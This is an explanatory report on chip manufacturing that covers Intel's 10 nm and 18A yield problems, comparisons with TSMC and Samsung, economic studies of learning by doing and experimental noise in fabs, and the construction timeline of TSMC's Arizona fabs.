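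Intel also replaced copper with cobalt in the two lowest levels of wiring. Copper atoms leak into the surrounding insulator, so copper wires need a lining. If the lining is 3 nm thick on each side, an 18 nm trench has room for only 12 nm of copper. Current can also push copper atoms along a very thin wire until the wire breaks. Cobalt needs less lining and resists this damage better, but it conducts less well. Intel also had to develop new ways to fill narrow trenches with cobalt without leaving holes and to polish it without corroding it.

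These choices could have made one another's faults worse. A filling recipe tuned for 18 nm trenches may leave a hole in a trench that patterning errors have narrowed to 12 nm. Faults also become harder to diagnose, because a broken circuit could be the result of a hole in the cobalt, a badly cut wire or a gate contact that never opened, all in the same few layers at the bottom of the chip.

Intel confirmed only part of this account. Krzanich blamed multiple patterning and the density target, and denied that anything was wrong with the chip designs. Swan, who succeeded him, also said in 2019 that the company had set too aggressive a target. The claim that the cobalt wiring and the new gate contacts ruined the yield came from analysts. Intel had publicly described both features in 2017, and outside laboratories found them when they took Cannon Lake apart, but their presence doesn't show that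 they caused the failures. The best public evidence against cobalt is that Intel went back to mainly copper for the lowest wires in its next process, though that change may have had more to do with cobalt's resistance than with yield.

The disabled graphics in Cannon Lake also led outsiders to conclude that yield was very poor. They were probably right, since graphics take up a large part of a small laptop chip, and a die with defects there can still be sold with the graphics switched off. Intel never published a defect density for 10 nm, so nobody outside the company can say how poor the yield was.

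### What TSMC did differently

TSMC began volume production of its 7 nm process in the spring of 2018, just as Intel announced its last long postponement. Despite their names, Intel's 10 nm and TSMC's 7 nm processes had similar transistor densities. Intel claimed about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, and estimates for TSMC's process were between 90 and 97 million. Neither process used EUV. Apple was selling phones with 7 nm chips by September, and the defect density of TSMC's process was below 0.1 by early 2019.

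The lack of EUV can't explain Intel's delay on its own, because TSMC made 7 nm chips without it, and SMIC later did too, using multiple patterning. TSMC's tightest wires had a pitch of 40 nm, which is about as far as double patterning can go. Intel's pitch was only 10 percent smaller, but it required quadruple patterning, which adds a second round of films and etches. TSMC used quadruple patterning for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, but fins make a simple, regular pattern, while wires need many irregular cuts. TSMC also kept copper for its wires.

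TSMC had also reached this density in two steps. Its 10 nm process, in volume production from about the start of 2017, roughly doubled the density of its 16 nm process, and its 7 nm process multiplied that by about 1.6. TSMC therefore gained more density in total than Intel was attempting, but it had a year of production between the two steps to find and fix problems.

All of this supports Krzanich's admission that Intel attempted too much at once. But the two companies also differed in their engineers, their customers and the transistor speeds they needed, so the comparison can't show which of Intel's choices did the most damage.

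The trouble may have gone beyond those choices, because Intel's next process was late too. In April 2018 Krzanich said that this process, then called 7 nm, would use EUV and return to a target of a 2.4-fold increase in density, and that he didn't expect similar problems. In July 2020 Intel announced that 7 nm yield was about a year behind plan because of a new defect. The 14 nm process had also been late, though by much less. Three late processes in a row suggest a weakness in how Intel developed processes or set its schedules, as well as bad luck with 10 nm.

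### Samsung's early start at 3 nm

Samsung had EUV when it started 3 nm production in June 2022, half a year before TSMC, but its production still ramped up slowly. It was the first company to manufacture gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds several thin sheets of silicon instead of covering three sides of a fin. To make them, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches out the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps, only about 10 nm high, with insulator and gate metal. Many possible faults are between the sheets, hidden from a microscope above the wafer.

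The first known customer made cryptocurrency-mining chips. These are small and repeat one simple circuit many times, so they suit a process with many defects. Samsung's own 3 nm phone processor, the Exynos 2500, missed the January 2025 launch of the main Galaxy phones and came out in a folding phone that July, three years after production began. Korean newspapers reported yields from below 20 percent to about 60 percent, for different chips and at different times. Samsung didn't publish a figure.

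TSMC kept fin transistors at 3 nm. It started production at the end of 2022, and the chips were in Apple's phones nine months later. It changed to gate-all-around transistors only at 2 nm, where it claims lower defect density than its earlier processes had at the same stage. This suggests that the new transistor is manageable but that adopting it first was difficult. Samsung's previous processes also had a poor reputation for yield, so the new transistor was probably not the only reason for Samsung's slow start.

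### Intel's 18A process

Intel's 18A process also combines two major changes. It uses gate-all-around transistors and supplies power through wires on the back of the wafer, which frees space for signals on the front. Intel first tested the back-side wiring on a chip with its older fin transistors, so that its engineers could find most of the wiring faults separately from any problems with the new transistors. It had not taken such a step with 10 nm. TSMC introduced gate-all-around at 2 nm and left back-side power for a later process.

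Intel originally planned to have its 18A process ready for manufacturing in the second half of 2024, but the first product, a laptop processor called Panther Lake, shipped at the end of 2025. In October 2025, chief financial officer David Zinsner said that yields were "adequate to address supply" but too low for normal profit margins. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind* (2025), he expected yields to support normal margins by the end of 2026 and to be acceptable by industry standards in 2027.

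A process can have a low defect density and still produce few sellable chips, as Intel's 18A may have done. In September 2024 Intel said that 18A had fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre. Panther Lake's main die is a little over 1 square centimetre, so the Poisson model gives a yield of at least 63 percent. But in August 2025 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that only about 10 percent of the dies had been good enough to sell that summer. Intel said the true yield was higher, and one source said that counting dies that missed some performance targets would raise the figure. If the report was even roughly right, most of the loss was parametric or systematic and wasn't counted in the defect density.

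Around the start of 2026, Intel executives told investors that 18A yields were improving by about 7 percent a month. If they meant that each month's yield was 1.07 times the last, yield would grow 2.25-fold in a year, for example from 40 to 90 percent. If they meant percentage points, the same rise would take about seven months. Without a starting yield or a clear definition of the rate, investors could infer little about when 18A would be ready for large dies.

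In January 2026, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that yields were in line with the company's plans but "still below where I want them to be". In July, the second-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) reported that yields were ahead of expectations and that 18A output was about 25 percent above target and more than 50 percent higher than in the previous quarter. The cost of the main Panther Lake model had fallen by roughly half since the start of the year.

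Better yield probably accounts for only part of that saving. If yield rose 7 percent a month for six months, each wafer would produce 1.5 times as many good dies, and the cost of each die would fall by a third. The rest could come from shorter cycle times and spreading the fab's fixed costs over many more wafers.

In its latest results, released on 29 October, Intel (2026) claimed "continued advancement of our process technology" but gave no yield for 18A. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) reported that better yields and shorter cycle times had reduced wafer costs across Intel's fabs. The manufacturing division still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, compared with $2.3 billion a year earlier. All these figures come from Intel, which is trying to attract outside customers, but shipments and costs are harder to exaggerate than yields, and both have improved. Unlike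 10 nm, 18A seems to be ramping up slowly but fairly normally.

### Whether more money or engineers would have helped

Intel had enough money and machines during the 10 nm delay. In the first quarter of 2018, it had free cash flow of $3.4 billion and paid shareholders $3.3 billion in dividends and share buybacks. Swan, then chief financial officer, said the company had bought 10 nm equipment that it hadn't yet used, and Krzanich said about 80 percent of Intel's equipment could be used for the previous or next process.

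Spare machines should have helped with research too, because Intel could run extra experimental lots without delaying its products. Engineers can test many possible fixes in parallel if they already have a list of suspected causes and the faults are independent. If one fault hides another, they have to remove the first before they can see the second. About eleven 12-week learning cycles fit one after another between late 2016 and mid-2019, or about twice as many if priority lots took half the time. Extra money might therefore have had little effect, but this is unproven because Intel didn't disclose how many cycles it needed or how many it ran at once.

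There is also some evidence that Intel wasn't trying as hard as it could. It announced 12,000 job cuts in 2016. In early 2018 its total spending was 4 percent lower than a year before, and research and development had fallen by about two percentage points as a share of revenue. Intel hasn't said how many experienced process engineers left. If the cuts removed people who knew how particular machines behaved, keeping them might have saved months that Intel could not have regained by hiring replacements later.

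In April 2018, an analyst asked why Intel didn't skip 10 nm and go straight to the next process, which would use EUV. Krzanich replied that what Intel learned at 10 nm would carry over to it. Given how late the next process was, skipping 10 nm would probably have left Intel waiting even longer for a new process.

A less ambitious target would probably have saved the most time. If Intel had judged better in about 2014 and chosen a 40 nm wire pitch, as TSMC did, it could have avoided quadruple patterning for the wires and perhaps had a working process in 2017 or 2018. By the time the problems were obvious, Intel couldn't easily undo the decision by spending more, because changing the pitch would have meant redesigning the chips as well. It may also have kept expecting the next fix to work.

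The delay had less effect on customers than on Intel. Krzanich said that Intel had improved the performance of its 14 nm chips by more than 70 percent since their introduction. Intel still ran short of 14 nm capacity in late 2018, partly because it was still using that capacity for products that should have moved to 10 nm. AMD had its processors made on TSMC's 7 nm process from 2019, and Nvidia used the same process for its A100 AI chip in 2020. Buyers could get advanced chips on time because a second manufacturer had succeeded. Today TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI logic dies, so if one of its processes were two and a half years late, Samsung and Intel could at first replace only a small part of the missing output.

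## Learning by doing in chip factories: what the production data show

Intel's 10 nm delay is a single case, and Intel never published the yields that would show how quickly its engineers learned. Economists have instead tried to measure learning across the whole industry, by comparing the cost of chips with the number made so far. They call the fall in cost that comes with accumulated production learning by doing. The usual formula is

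cost = starting cost × Q^(−b)

where Q is total output so far, as a multiple of output at the starting point, and b measures how fast firms learn. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 20 percent. Eight times the output is three doublings, which bring the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent of where it started.

At a constant rate of production, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before. A fab's cumulative output at the end of month 24 is eight times its total at the end of month 3. The next eightfold increase takes until month 192, long after the process is no longer advanced.

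Higher yield can supply only the early savings. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of a chip by 20 percent, and the cost of a wafer stays the same, each doubling requires 25 percent more working chips per wafer. Three doublings could raise yield from 40 to 78 percent, and a fourth could raise it to 98 percent, but a fifth would require a yield above 100 percent. After the fourth, further savings have to come from cheaper wafers.

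### Memory chips from 1974 to 1992

For years, people in the industry said that chip costs fell by 28 percent each time cumulative output doubled. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this figure to the US Commerce Department. The department had calculated it from average prices between 1964 and 1975, which it took from an investment bank's newsletter. But prices also fall when new competitors squeeze profit margins, so a price trend alone can overstate how much costs fell through learning.

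Irwin and Klenow had quarterly shipments from 32 firms for seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. They had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's cost from the market price and the firm's market share:

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 comes from their assumption that buyers purchase 1.8 percent fewer chips when the price rises by 1 percent. On this formula, a firm with 18 percent of the market has a cost equal to 90 percent of the price. This cost is net of the future savings the firm expects from making one more chip now, so it can be lower than what the firm currently spends.

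They found that costs fell by 14 to 29 percent with each doubling of experience, depending on the chip, and by 20 percent on average. Firms also learned from their competitors' output, but one more chip from a competitor reduced a firm's cost only about 0.3 times as much as one more chip of its own. Firms learned as much from competitors abroad as from those at home. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many people at the time believed they did.

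Most firms had small market shares, so the discounted experience they gained from other firms added up. A firm that had made 10 percent of all the chips so far would have 10 units of experience from its own production and 27 from everyone else's. If TSMC had made 90 percent of all advanced chips and the same weights applied, competitors would supply only about 3 percent of its experience. Spillovers therefore help other firms catch up but do little to speed up the leader, on which today's AI chips mainly depend.

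The effect of output is hard to separate from the effect of time, because cumulative output rises every quarter while machines, materials and other things also improve. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate was 18 percent, almost unchanged. But the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18 to 1 percent, and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19 to 32 percent. The average is therefore more believable than the figure for any one generation.

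Experience with one generation of memory seldom helped much with the next. It made a meaningful difference in only two of the seven cases tested, and several firms successfully entered the market without having made the previous generation. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that experience with the process just before a new one made firms more likely to adopt it, while experience with older processes didn't. These results are compatible, since a firm may need recent experience to attempt a new process at all and still have to learn most of what determines its costs. Alternatively, well-run firms may be more likely both to have made the last generation and to adopt the next.

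### Foundry wafers from 2004 to 2019

Memory makers produce huge numbers of identical chips, while foundries make many designs on each process. The main evidence on foundries comes from a survey of chip designers about what they pay for wafers. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used responses up to 2014 and reported that learning by doing was smaller than people in the industry believed. In a 2026 revision with data up to 2019, they reached the opposite conclusion, with a learning rate of about 22 percent.

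The new estimate depends heavily on whose output counts as experience. The table compares it with the memory estimates.

| Estimate | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Cost after eight times the experience |
|---|---|---|
| Older industry figure | 28% | 37% |
| Irwin and Klenow, average for memory | 20% | 51% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, own output on the same process only | 4.5% | 87% |
| The same, adding own output on other processes | 12.4% | 67% |
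| The same, adding other countries' output | 22.3% | 47% |

The rate rises down the last three rows because of latecomers such as China. Chinese foundries started selling 90 nm wafers at lower prices than foundries in Taiwan and Japan, and their prices then fell slowly. That slow decline looks like slow learning if only a foundry's own output counts, but if foreign output counts too, the Chinese foundries had already learned a lot before they sold their first wafer.

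This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the preferred version of the model, a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad. A newcomer that has learned only from foreign wafers should therefore have about twice the leader's costs if it has no other advantages. The Chinese foundries charged less, so something else must have helped them. Goldberg and colleagues adjust for wages and for average subsidies in each country, but say they can't rule out extra subsidies in the first years of production.

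The data have other weaknesses. They identify the country where a wafer was made but not the company, so the model treats each country as one firm. That is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so for the United States. The prices are also per wafer. When yield improves, a customer gets more working chips from each wafer even if the wafer price doesn't change, so the estimate may miss much of the learning that matters most for AI chips. On the other hand, foundries can afford to charge less for an old process once they have paid for its machines, and that price drop could look like learning.

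In both versions, the economists drew their conclusion from patterns in the prices. Because the two conclusions are so different, a figure of roughly 20 percent for foundries is much less certain than its agreement with the memory estimate suggests.

### Whether the curve measures tacit knowledge

Learning curves, often cited as evidence that chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge, are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. Suppose an engineer discovers that an etching chamber starts shedding particles after 2,000 wafers, and has technicians clean it after 1,800. Yield rises, and the knowledge is entirely in writing. Or a supplier may redesign a valve so that it leaks less, which raises yield in every fab that installs it. A technician's growing feel for her machines would produce the same curve, so output and price data can't show which of these caused it. Data on what happened to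 yield when experienced people left would be more informative.

The pattern of spillovers is slightly better evidence that much of the knowledge is tacit, though it is mixed. A firm learns far more from its own production than from a competitor's, as tacit knowledge would predict. But secrecy would have the same effect, and so would fixes that suit only one fab's machines. If know-how spread mainly through engineers changing jobs, it should also have spread more easily within countries than between them, especially in the United States, where engineers moved often. Irwin and Klenow found no such difference. Equipment suppliers could explain this, because they sell to fabs in every country and can pass on improvements with their machines.

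*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), by Nile Hatch and David Mowery, provides more direct evidence that yields improved because engineers worked on improving them, not simply because a fab processed more wafers. Hatch and Mowery also found that a new process disrupted a fab's existing ones, since both needed the same engineers and machines. Some knowledge was specific to the place where engineers had developed a process, and the firm lost it when the process moved into production elsewhere.

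If this is right, the formula at the start of this section leaves out the main cause of learning. Doubling output would not double the rate of learning unless the fab also did more engineering work. A company with several new processes under way could also run short of experienced engineers before it ran short of money.

Fabs with similar machines perform very differently. In the 1990s, Robert Leachman and colleagues at Berkeley compared fabs in the United States, Asia and Europe and found that defect densities for similar processes often differed by a factor of two or more. The better fabs tended to collect detailed data automatically and to organise their staff around solving problems. Good data systems record knowledge, so this is some evidence that fabs can write down much of what they need to know. But the comparison can't show how much a poor fab would gain by copying a good one's systems,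 because the good fab may also have had better engineers.

### Why experiments often give the wrong answer

Engineers learn by trying changes, and random variation in yield makes it hard to tell whether a change has worked. Suppose a fab processes some lots in the usual way and others with a new recipe, and yield varies from lot to lot with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The number of lots it needs in each group is about

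2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / true gain)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the change has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. The fab needs about 390 lots in each group to detect a gain of 1 point, but only about 44 to detect a gain of 3 points. If it starts 20 lots of the product a week, the experiment uses 39 weeks of production for the 1-point gain and a little over four for the 3-point gain.

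Fabs can test a new recipe much better by splitting each lot. Half of the wafers get the new recipe at one step, and all of them go through every other step together. Anything that affects the whole lot then affects both halves equally and cancels out when they are compared, but differences between wafers in the same lot remain.

*Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) measured how much trouble these remaining differences cause. Bohn obtained yields for every wafer in ordinary production lots from five plants, two of which supplied data from several dates. He then simulated experiments by repeatedly drawing two groups of 12 wafers from the same lot and comparing their average yields. Because both groups had received the same treatment, any difference was noise. He then added an imaginary improvement to one group and calculated how often an engineer would miss it by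 choosing the method with the higher average yield.

| True improvement in yield | Chance of missing it, best plant | Chance of missing it, worst plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 3% | 18.5% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 3 percent improvement raises a yield of 50 percent to 51.5 percent. Tossing a coin would miss half of all improvements, and even the best plant did only moderately better at detecting a 1 percent improvement. Bohn reported that after a process's first year, most improvements were between 0.5 and 3 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent improvement, the best plant would have needed about 41 split lots and the worst about 630.

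Small yield improvements are still worth finding. On his figures, one extra percentage point of yield on a typical product was worth $250,000 to $2.5 million a year. Fifty improvements of 0.4 percent each would raise yield by over a fifth.

Noise also leads engineers to adopt harmful changes. At the worst plant, a change that reduced yield by 3 percent would have looked like an improvement 40.5 percent of the time. An engineer there who thought a change equally likely to raise or lower yield by 3 percent should have been only about 60 percent confident, after a favourable result, that it had raised yield. In a plant like that, an engineer's judgement about which changes make physical sense matters almost as much as the experiment, so unwritten experience could be very valuable.

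Plants didn't reliably become less noisy with age. One plant improved a lot between 12 and 18 months after the start of production, then got worse, and was only slightly better at three years than at 18 months. A foreign subcontractor had about half as much noise before it qualified for production as another plant, making the same product with the same process, had after 18 months.

Some of the true error rates were probably higher than the simulated ones. One engineer had chosen lots that had lost few wafers, and real experimental lots need special handling, which causes mistakes. One of Bohn's informants thought that plants processed up to a third of experimental lots wrongly.

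All these data are more than thirty years old, and modern fabs have better ways to run experiments. In a message published in Gelman's *Chasing the noise in industrial A/B testing* (2018), Bohn limited the finding to the methods standard at the time. The biggest advance is that engineers often don't need to wait for the final yield. If a new recipe changes line width by 1 nm and wafers normally vary by 0.5 nm, the formula above requires only four wafers in each group, and engineers can measure them the same day. But they must already know that the change in width will improve yield.

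### Output or experiments

During a ramp, the period when a new process rises to full volume, experiments compete with production for machines. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-up* (Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn, 2001) is a mathematical model of this trade-off rather than a study of fab data. Early experiments reduce output when a new chip sells for its highest price, but they are also the most valuable because any improvement they produce raises the yield of every later wafer.

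Suppose a fab can process 10,000 wafers a month with a yield of 40 percent, and uses 1,000 of them for experiments in one month. It loses as many working dies as 400 perfect wafers would hold. If the process has 18 months of production left, the experiments make up for this loss if they raise yield by 0.22 percentage points. With three months left, they need to raise it by 1.3 points. If dies sell for twice as much now as they will on average later, the required gains double.

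The fab may not be able to tell whether the early experiments worked, even though they look like good value. A thousand wafers are 40 lots, or 20 in each group. With the 5-point variation assumed above, and whole lots rather than split ones, that comparison would reliably detect only gains of about 4.4 points or more. Detecting a gain of 0.22 points would take about 8,000 lots in each group. Many changes that would easily repay their cost therefore produce gains too small to confirm from yield alone, so the fab has to rely on split lots, earlier measurements and engineers' judgement.

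Managers who think that yield rises automatically with output will run too few experiments, especially when customers are waiting for every wafer. A separate development fab avoids some of the conflict between experimenting and filling orders, because its wafers aren't for sale. But if some knowledge is specific to the site where engineers gained it, as Hatch and Mowery found, engineers still have to run some experiments on the production line.

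## TSMC in Arizona: building a fab and moving a working process into it

Hatch and Mowery's work suggests that firms might lose a lot of knowledge when they move a process. If they do, a new fab should start with much lower yields than the old one, even with the same machines. TSMC's first fab in Arizona is a good recent test because it runs a process that already worked well in Taiwan. Its timeline also shows how long each stage of building a fab can take.

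### From announcement to production

TSMC announced the fab in May 2020, according to AZ Big Media. The company planned to spend $12 billion on a plant that would process 20,000 wafers a month and start production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021. In December 2022 President Biden attended a ceremony for the arrival of the first machines. That month TSMC (2022) still expected production to start in 2024, using N4, a later version of its 5 nm process.

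In July 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production to 2025. Mark Liu, then its chairman, blamed a shortage of workers skilled at installing machines in a chip factory, and said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. Arizona's construction unions rejected this explanation and accused the company of looking for an excuse to bring in foreign workers. The two sides reached an agreement on training and staffing that December.

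Mass production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). TrendForce counted the plant as a year late, which matches the 2023 postponement but not the actual start. The fab was either about nine months late or on time, depending on whether TSMC had originally meant early 2024 or the end of that year.

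TSMC also sent several hundred newly hired American engineers to its Taiwanese fabs, many of them for a year or more, and brought experienced staff from Taiwan to Arizona. Press reports in 2024 put the Arizona workforce at about 2,200 people, roughly half of them from Taiwan. It has since grown to more than 3,500, but TSMC doesn't appear to have published a current breakdown.

### The site in December 2026

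The first fab makes chips for Apple, AMD and Nvidia, among others. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, Apple's Tim Cook said the site would make more than 100 million advanced chips for Apple that year, according to Mint. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD had shipped millions of its top server processors from the site. AI dies made in Arizona still have to go to Asia for packaging.

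The fab is still a small part of TSMC. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was just over NT$40 billion (about $1.3 billion), or about 3 percent of the company's total, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (何, 2026). If a 4 nm wafer sells for $16,000 to $20,000, the fab sold 21,000 to 27,000 wafers a month, slightly more than TSMC planned in 2020. This estimate is rough because the revenue figure is third-hand and the wafer price is an assumption.

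The second fab's building is complete and TSMC is installing machines, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase as Company Advances $265 Billion*. The fab is due to start mass production at 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027. In October chief executive C.C. Wei described that date as slightly earlier than planned, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. But in 2022 TSMC had expected the fab to start in 2026, and in 2024 it moved the date back.

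Construction of the third fab began at the end of April 2025, as Evertiq (2025) reported at the time, so Focus Taiwan's date of 2026 must be wrong. Machines are due there in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles as fabs and packaging ramp* (Chen, 2026). Mint reported that the fourth fab broke ground in March 2026, although TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, still described the work there as preparatory in July.

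President Trump said at the December ceremony that the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4 nm chips. TSMC's statement lists A14, its 1.4 nm process, among those it plans for Arizona but gives no date, according to People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*. If the fifth fab's building takes as long to construct as the third's, its first machines will arrive in about May 2029. A14 production is due to begin before then, so the first A14 chips will almost certainly come from Taiwan.

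Reports also differ on how much TSMC has promised to spend. TSMC (2025) announced a total of $165 billion in March 2025 and added $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion. At the December ceremony Wei mentioned $100 billion again, and Trump added it to that total to get $365 billion. Mint gave both $165 billion and $265 billion in the same article. TSMC then told Reuters by email that the official figure was still $265 billion (*TSMC affirme n'avoir pas augmenté son investissement dans son usine de l'Arizona*), and its website gives the same total.

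The $265 billion plan has no published schedule. It covers 12 fabs and packaging plants, plus a research centre, but only one of the fabs is in production.

### How long each stage took

The table divides the first fab's history into five stages, with boundaries at the announcement, the groundbreaking, the first machine, the first engineering wafers (in April 2024) and the start of mass production.

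| Stage | First Arizona fab | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and permits | 11 months | 12 to 18 months for permits on some large US projects |
| Shell and cleanroom | 20 months | 29 months planned at the third Arizona fab |
| Machine installation | 16 months | 9 to 12 months planned at the second Arizona fab, including qualification |
| Qualification | 6 to 8 months | At least 4 to 5 months for wafer processing and reliability tests |
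| Ramp to planned output | About 18 months | Output roughly doubled between mid-2025 and mid-2026 |

The permit estimate appears in *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and in other policy reports. They all took it from the same 2017 White House study, so it is a single estimate. The first Arizona fab took less than a year to reach groundbreaking, though TSMC may have obtained some permits later. The permit may have held up construction of the third fab. Work started within hours of its arrival, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*.

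The shell is the building without its chipmaking machines. It needs filtered air, space under the cleanroom for pumps and pipes, and a structure stiff enough to protect the lithography machines from vibration. The second fab's shell took almost four years, but that doesn't show how fast a shell can be built. TSMC had little reason to hurry because it had postponed the fab's opening while still negotiating subsidies with the US government.

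A single EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, and each tool installed in the fab needs its own connections for power, gases, water, exhaust and vacuum. Intel's engineers treated installation as a production line in a set of papers (Intel, 1998). The machines were the goods, and the electricians, pipe fitters and qualification technicians were the bottleneck. Liu described the same bottleneck in Arizona 25 years later.

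During qualification, engineers run test wafers, compare the results with those from an existing fab, and make complete chips for customers to test. Processing the wafers takes 10 to 15 weeks, and a standard reliability test then runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Qualification would therefore take four or five months even if nothing went wrong. More staff could shorten installation but would do little to speed up qualification.

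A fab can start ramping up production before all its machines are installed. Intel's engineers described starting with one or a few machines of each type and feeding in more wafers as others arrived. They also noted that the fastest ramp isn't always the most profitable, since a company can pay for extra installers and then make more chips than it can sell. The 18 months in Arizona may therefore partly reflect how quickly customers moved orders there.

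These stages help explain why SIA and Intel quote such different building times for fabs. In Arizona, TSMC took 20 months from groundbreaking to the first machine, about 43 months to mass production and about five years to planned output. Anyone who quotes a building time should say which of these events it runs to.

TSMC expects the second fab to go from first machines to mass production in 9 to 12 months, compared with 22 to 24 at the first, though it has yet to meet that schedule. Installers and engineers who have done the job once should be faster. Part of the difference may arise because the first fab's time is counted from a ceremony in 2022, which probably took place before the building was ready for machines in large numbers.

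If it does, a company with an empty shell could add a fab's worth of output much faster than the usual building times suggest. The shell accounts for 20 to 40 percent of a new fab's capital cost, so the shell of a $20 billion fab would cost $4 billion to $8 billion. That is expensive, but a chipmaker that expected a sudden rise in demand might find it worthwhile if it could also get the machines.

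### Why fabs take longer to build in some countries

The most systematic comparison is VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It uses an industry database to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020.

| Region | Average days |
|---|---|
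| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| The Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Fabs worldwide took an average of 682 days to build. Over the whole period, fabs in the Americas took less than three months longer than those in Taiwan. In the 2010s the gap widened to nine months, with averages of 918 days in the United States and 642 in Taiwan.

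The recent US average covers only 22 fabs, so one unusual project could distort it. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left it empty for several years because it didn't need the capacity, and started production in 2020. If the data count Fab 42 as taking the full nine years, the other 21 US fabs averaged about 800 days, and the gap with Taiwan shrinks to about five months. The averages also mix large and small fabs and leave out expansions of existing plants.

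Time spent getting permits before construction can't explain any of this gap, because VerWey counted from the start of construction. He still blames regulation for much of the slow pace in the United States. He noted that federal environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average, and warned that new fabs might need them if they took government subsidies. TSMC avoided such a wait at its first Arizona fab by starting construction before Congress passed the subsidy law. In 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from this kind of review.

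Regulation can also slow a fab that is already running. Intel's plant in Aloha, Oregon, had a flexible air permit that let it make 150 to 200 changes to machines and processes without a separate review for each, as long as total emissions stayed within a limit. VerWey reports that this saved hundreds of business days.

Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, gives a larger difference between the two countries. It says a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte's figures include permits and design. They must also stop before production starts, because 19 months is less than VerWey's average for Taiwan from the start of construction to production. Exyte attributes the difference to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock.

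McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* says that the United States had not built fabs on a large scale for more than 20 years, so few builders knew how to do it. That may be too strong, since VerWey counted 22 new US fabs in the 2010s, though that was down from 55 in the 1990s.

A closer comparison is TSMC's main 5 nm fab in Tainan, where the company broke ground in January 2018 and was in volume production by the second quarter of 2020, about 28 months later. The Arizona fab took about 43 months with a version of the same process, even though TSMC was introducing that process for the first time in Tainan. The physics of chipmaking can't explain the extra 15 months, because the machines and process steps were nearly the same.

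Some physical differences between sites matter. Arizona is hot and dry, and TSMC is building a plant there to recycle at least 90 percent of its water. But the fab went into production years before that plant is due to open, so water doesn't seem to have caused the delay. Labour, construction practices and local experience are more likely causes.

Local opposition and environmental reviews can also stop a project before it starts. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* describes such delays at Micron's planned memory fab in New York and two other US chip plants. Governments could remove many of these delays if they wanted chips urgently enough. They couldn't easily cut the remaining time, which is closer to the 28 months in Tainan than to the 43 in Arizona.

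### Intel's Copy Exactly policy

Once a fab has its machines, engineers have to get the process working there. In the 1980s Intel's yields dropped every time it moved a new process from development into a factory, and took months to recover. Managers called the dip the "Intel U", after its shape on a chart. This happened partly because each factory's engineers made their own improvements during the move. They might buy a newer machine or adjust a recipe to suit local habits, and then they had to learn separately how to make their version work.

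Intel's answer was a policy called Copy Exactly, which it fully introduced in the 1990s. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless that was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. This included the machines, recipes, suppliers, training and plumbing, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. An Intel executive said in a talk on the website of Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, STVP (2024), that the factories also had the same paint and tiles.

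Intel's engineers copied these details without having shown that each one mattered, because some that seemed trivial had turned out to matter a great deal. In one case, the length of a cooling hose on an electrode had a disastrous effect on the process. Air pressure and the temperature of rinse water could also affect results.

Copying also makes faults easier to find. Suppose a new factory differs from the old one in 40 ways and has a low yield. Engineers may have to test all 40 differences, and if the fault appears only when two occur together, there are 780 pairs to consider. With only two differences, a single experiment can test each one and the combination. At one Intel factory, engineers took no more than a week to trace a subtle fault in the metal wiring to a typing error in a recipe, because so little else differed from the original factory.

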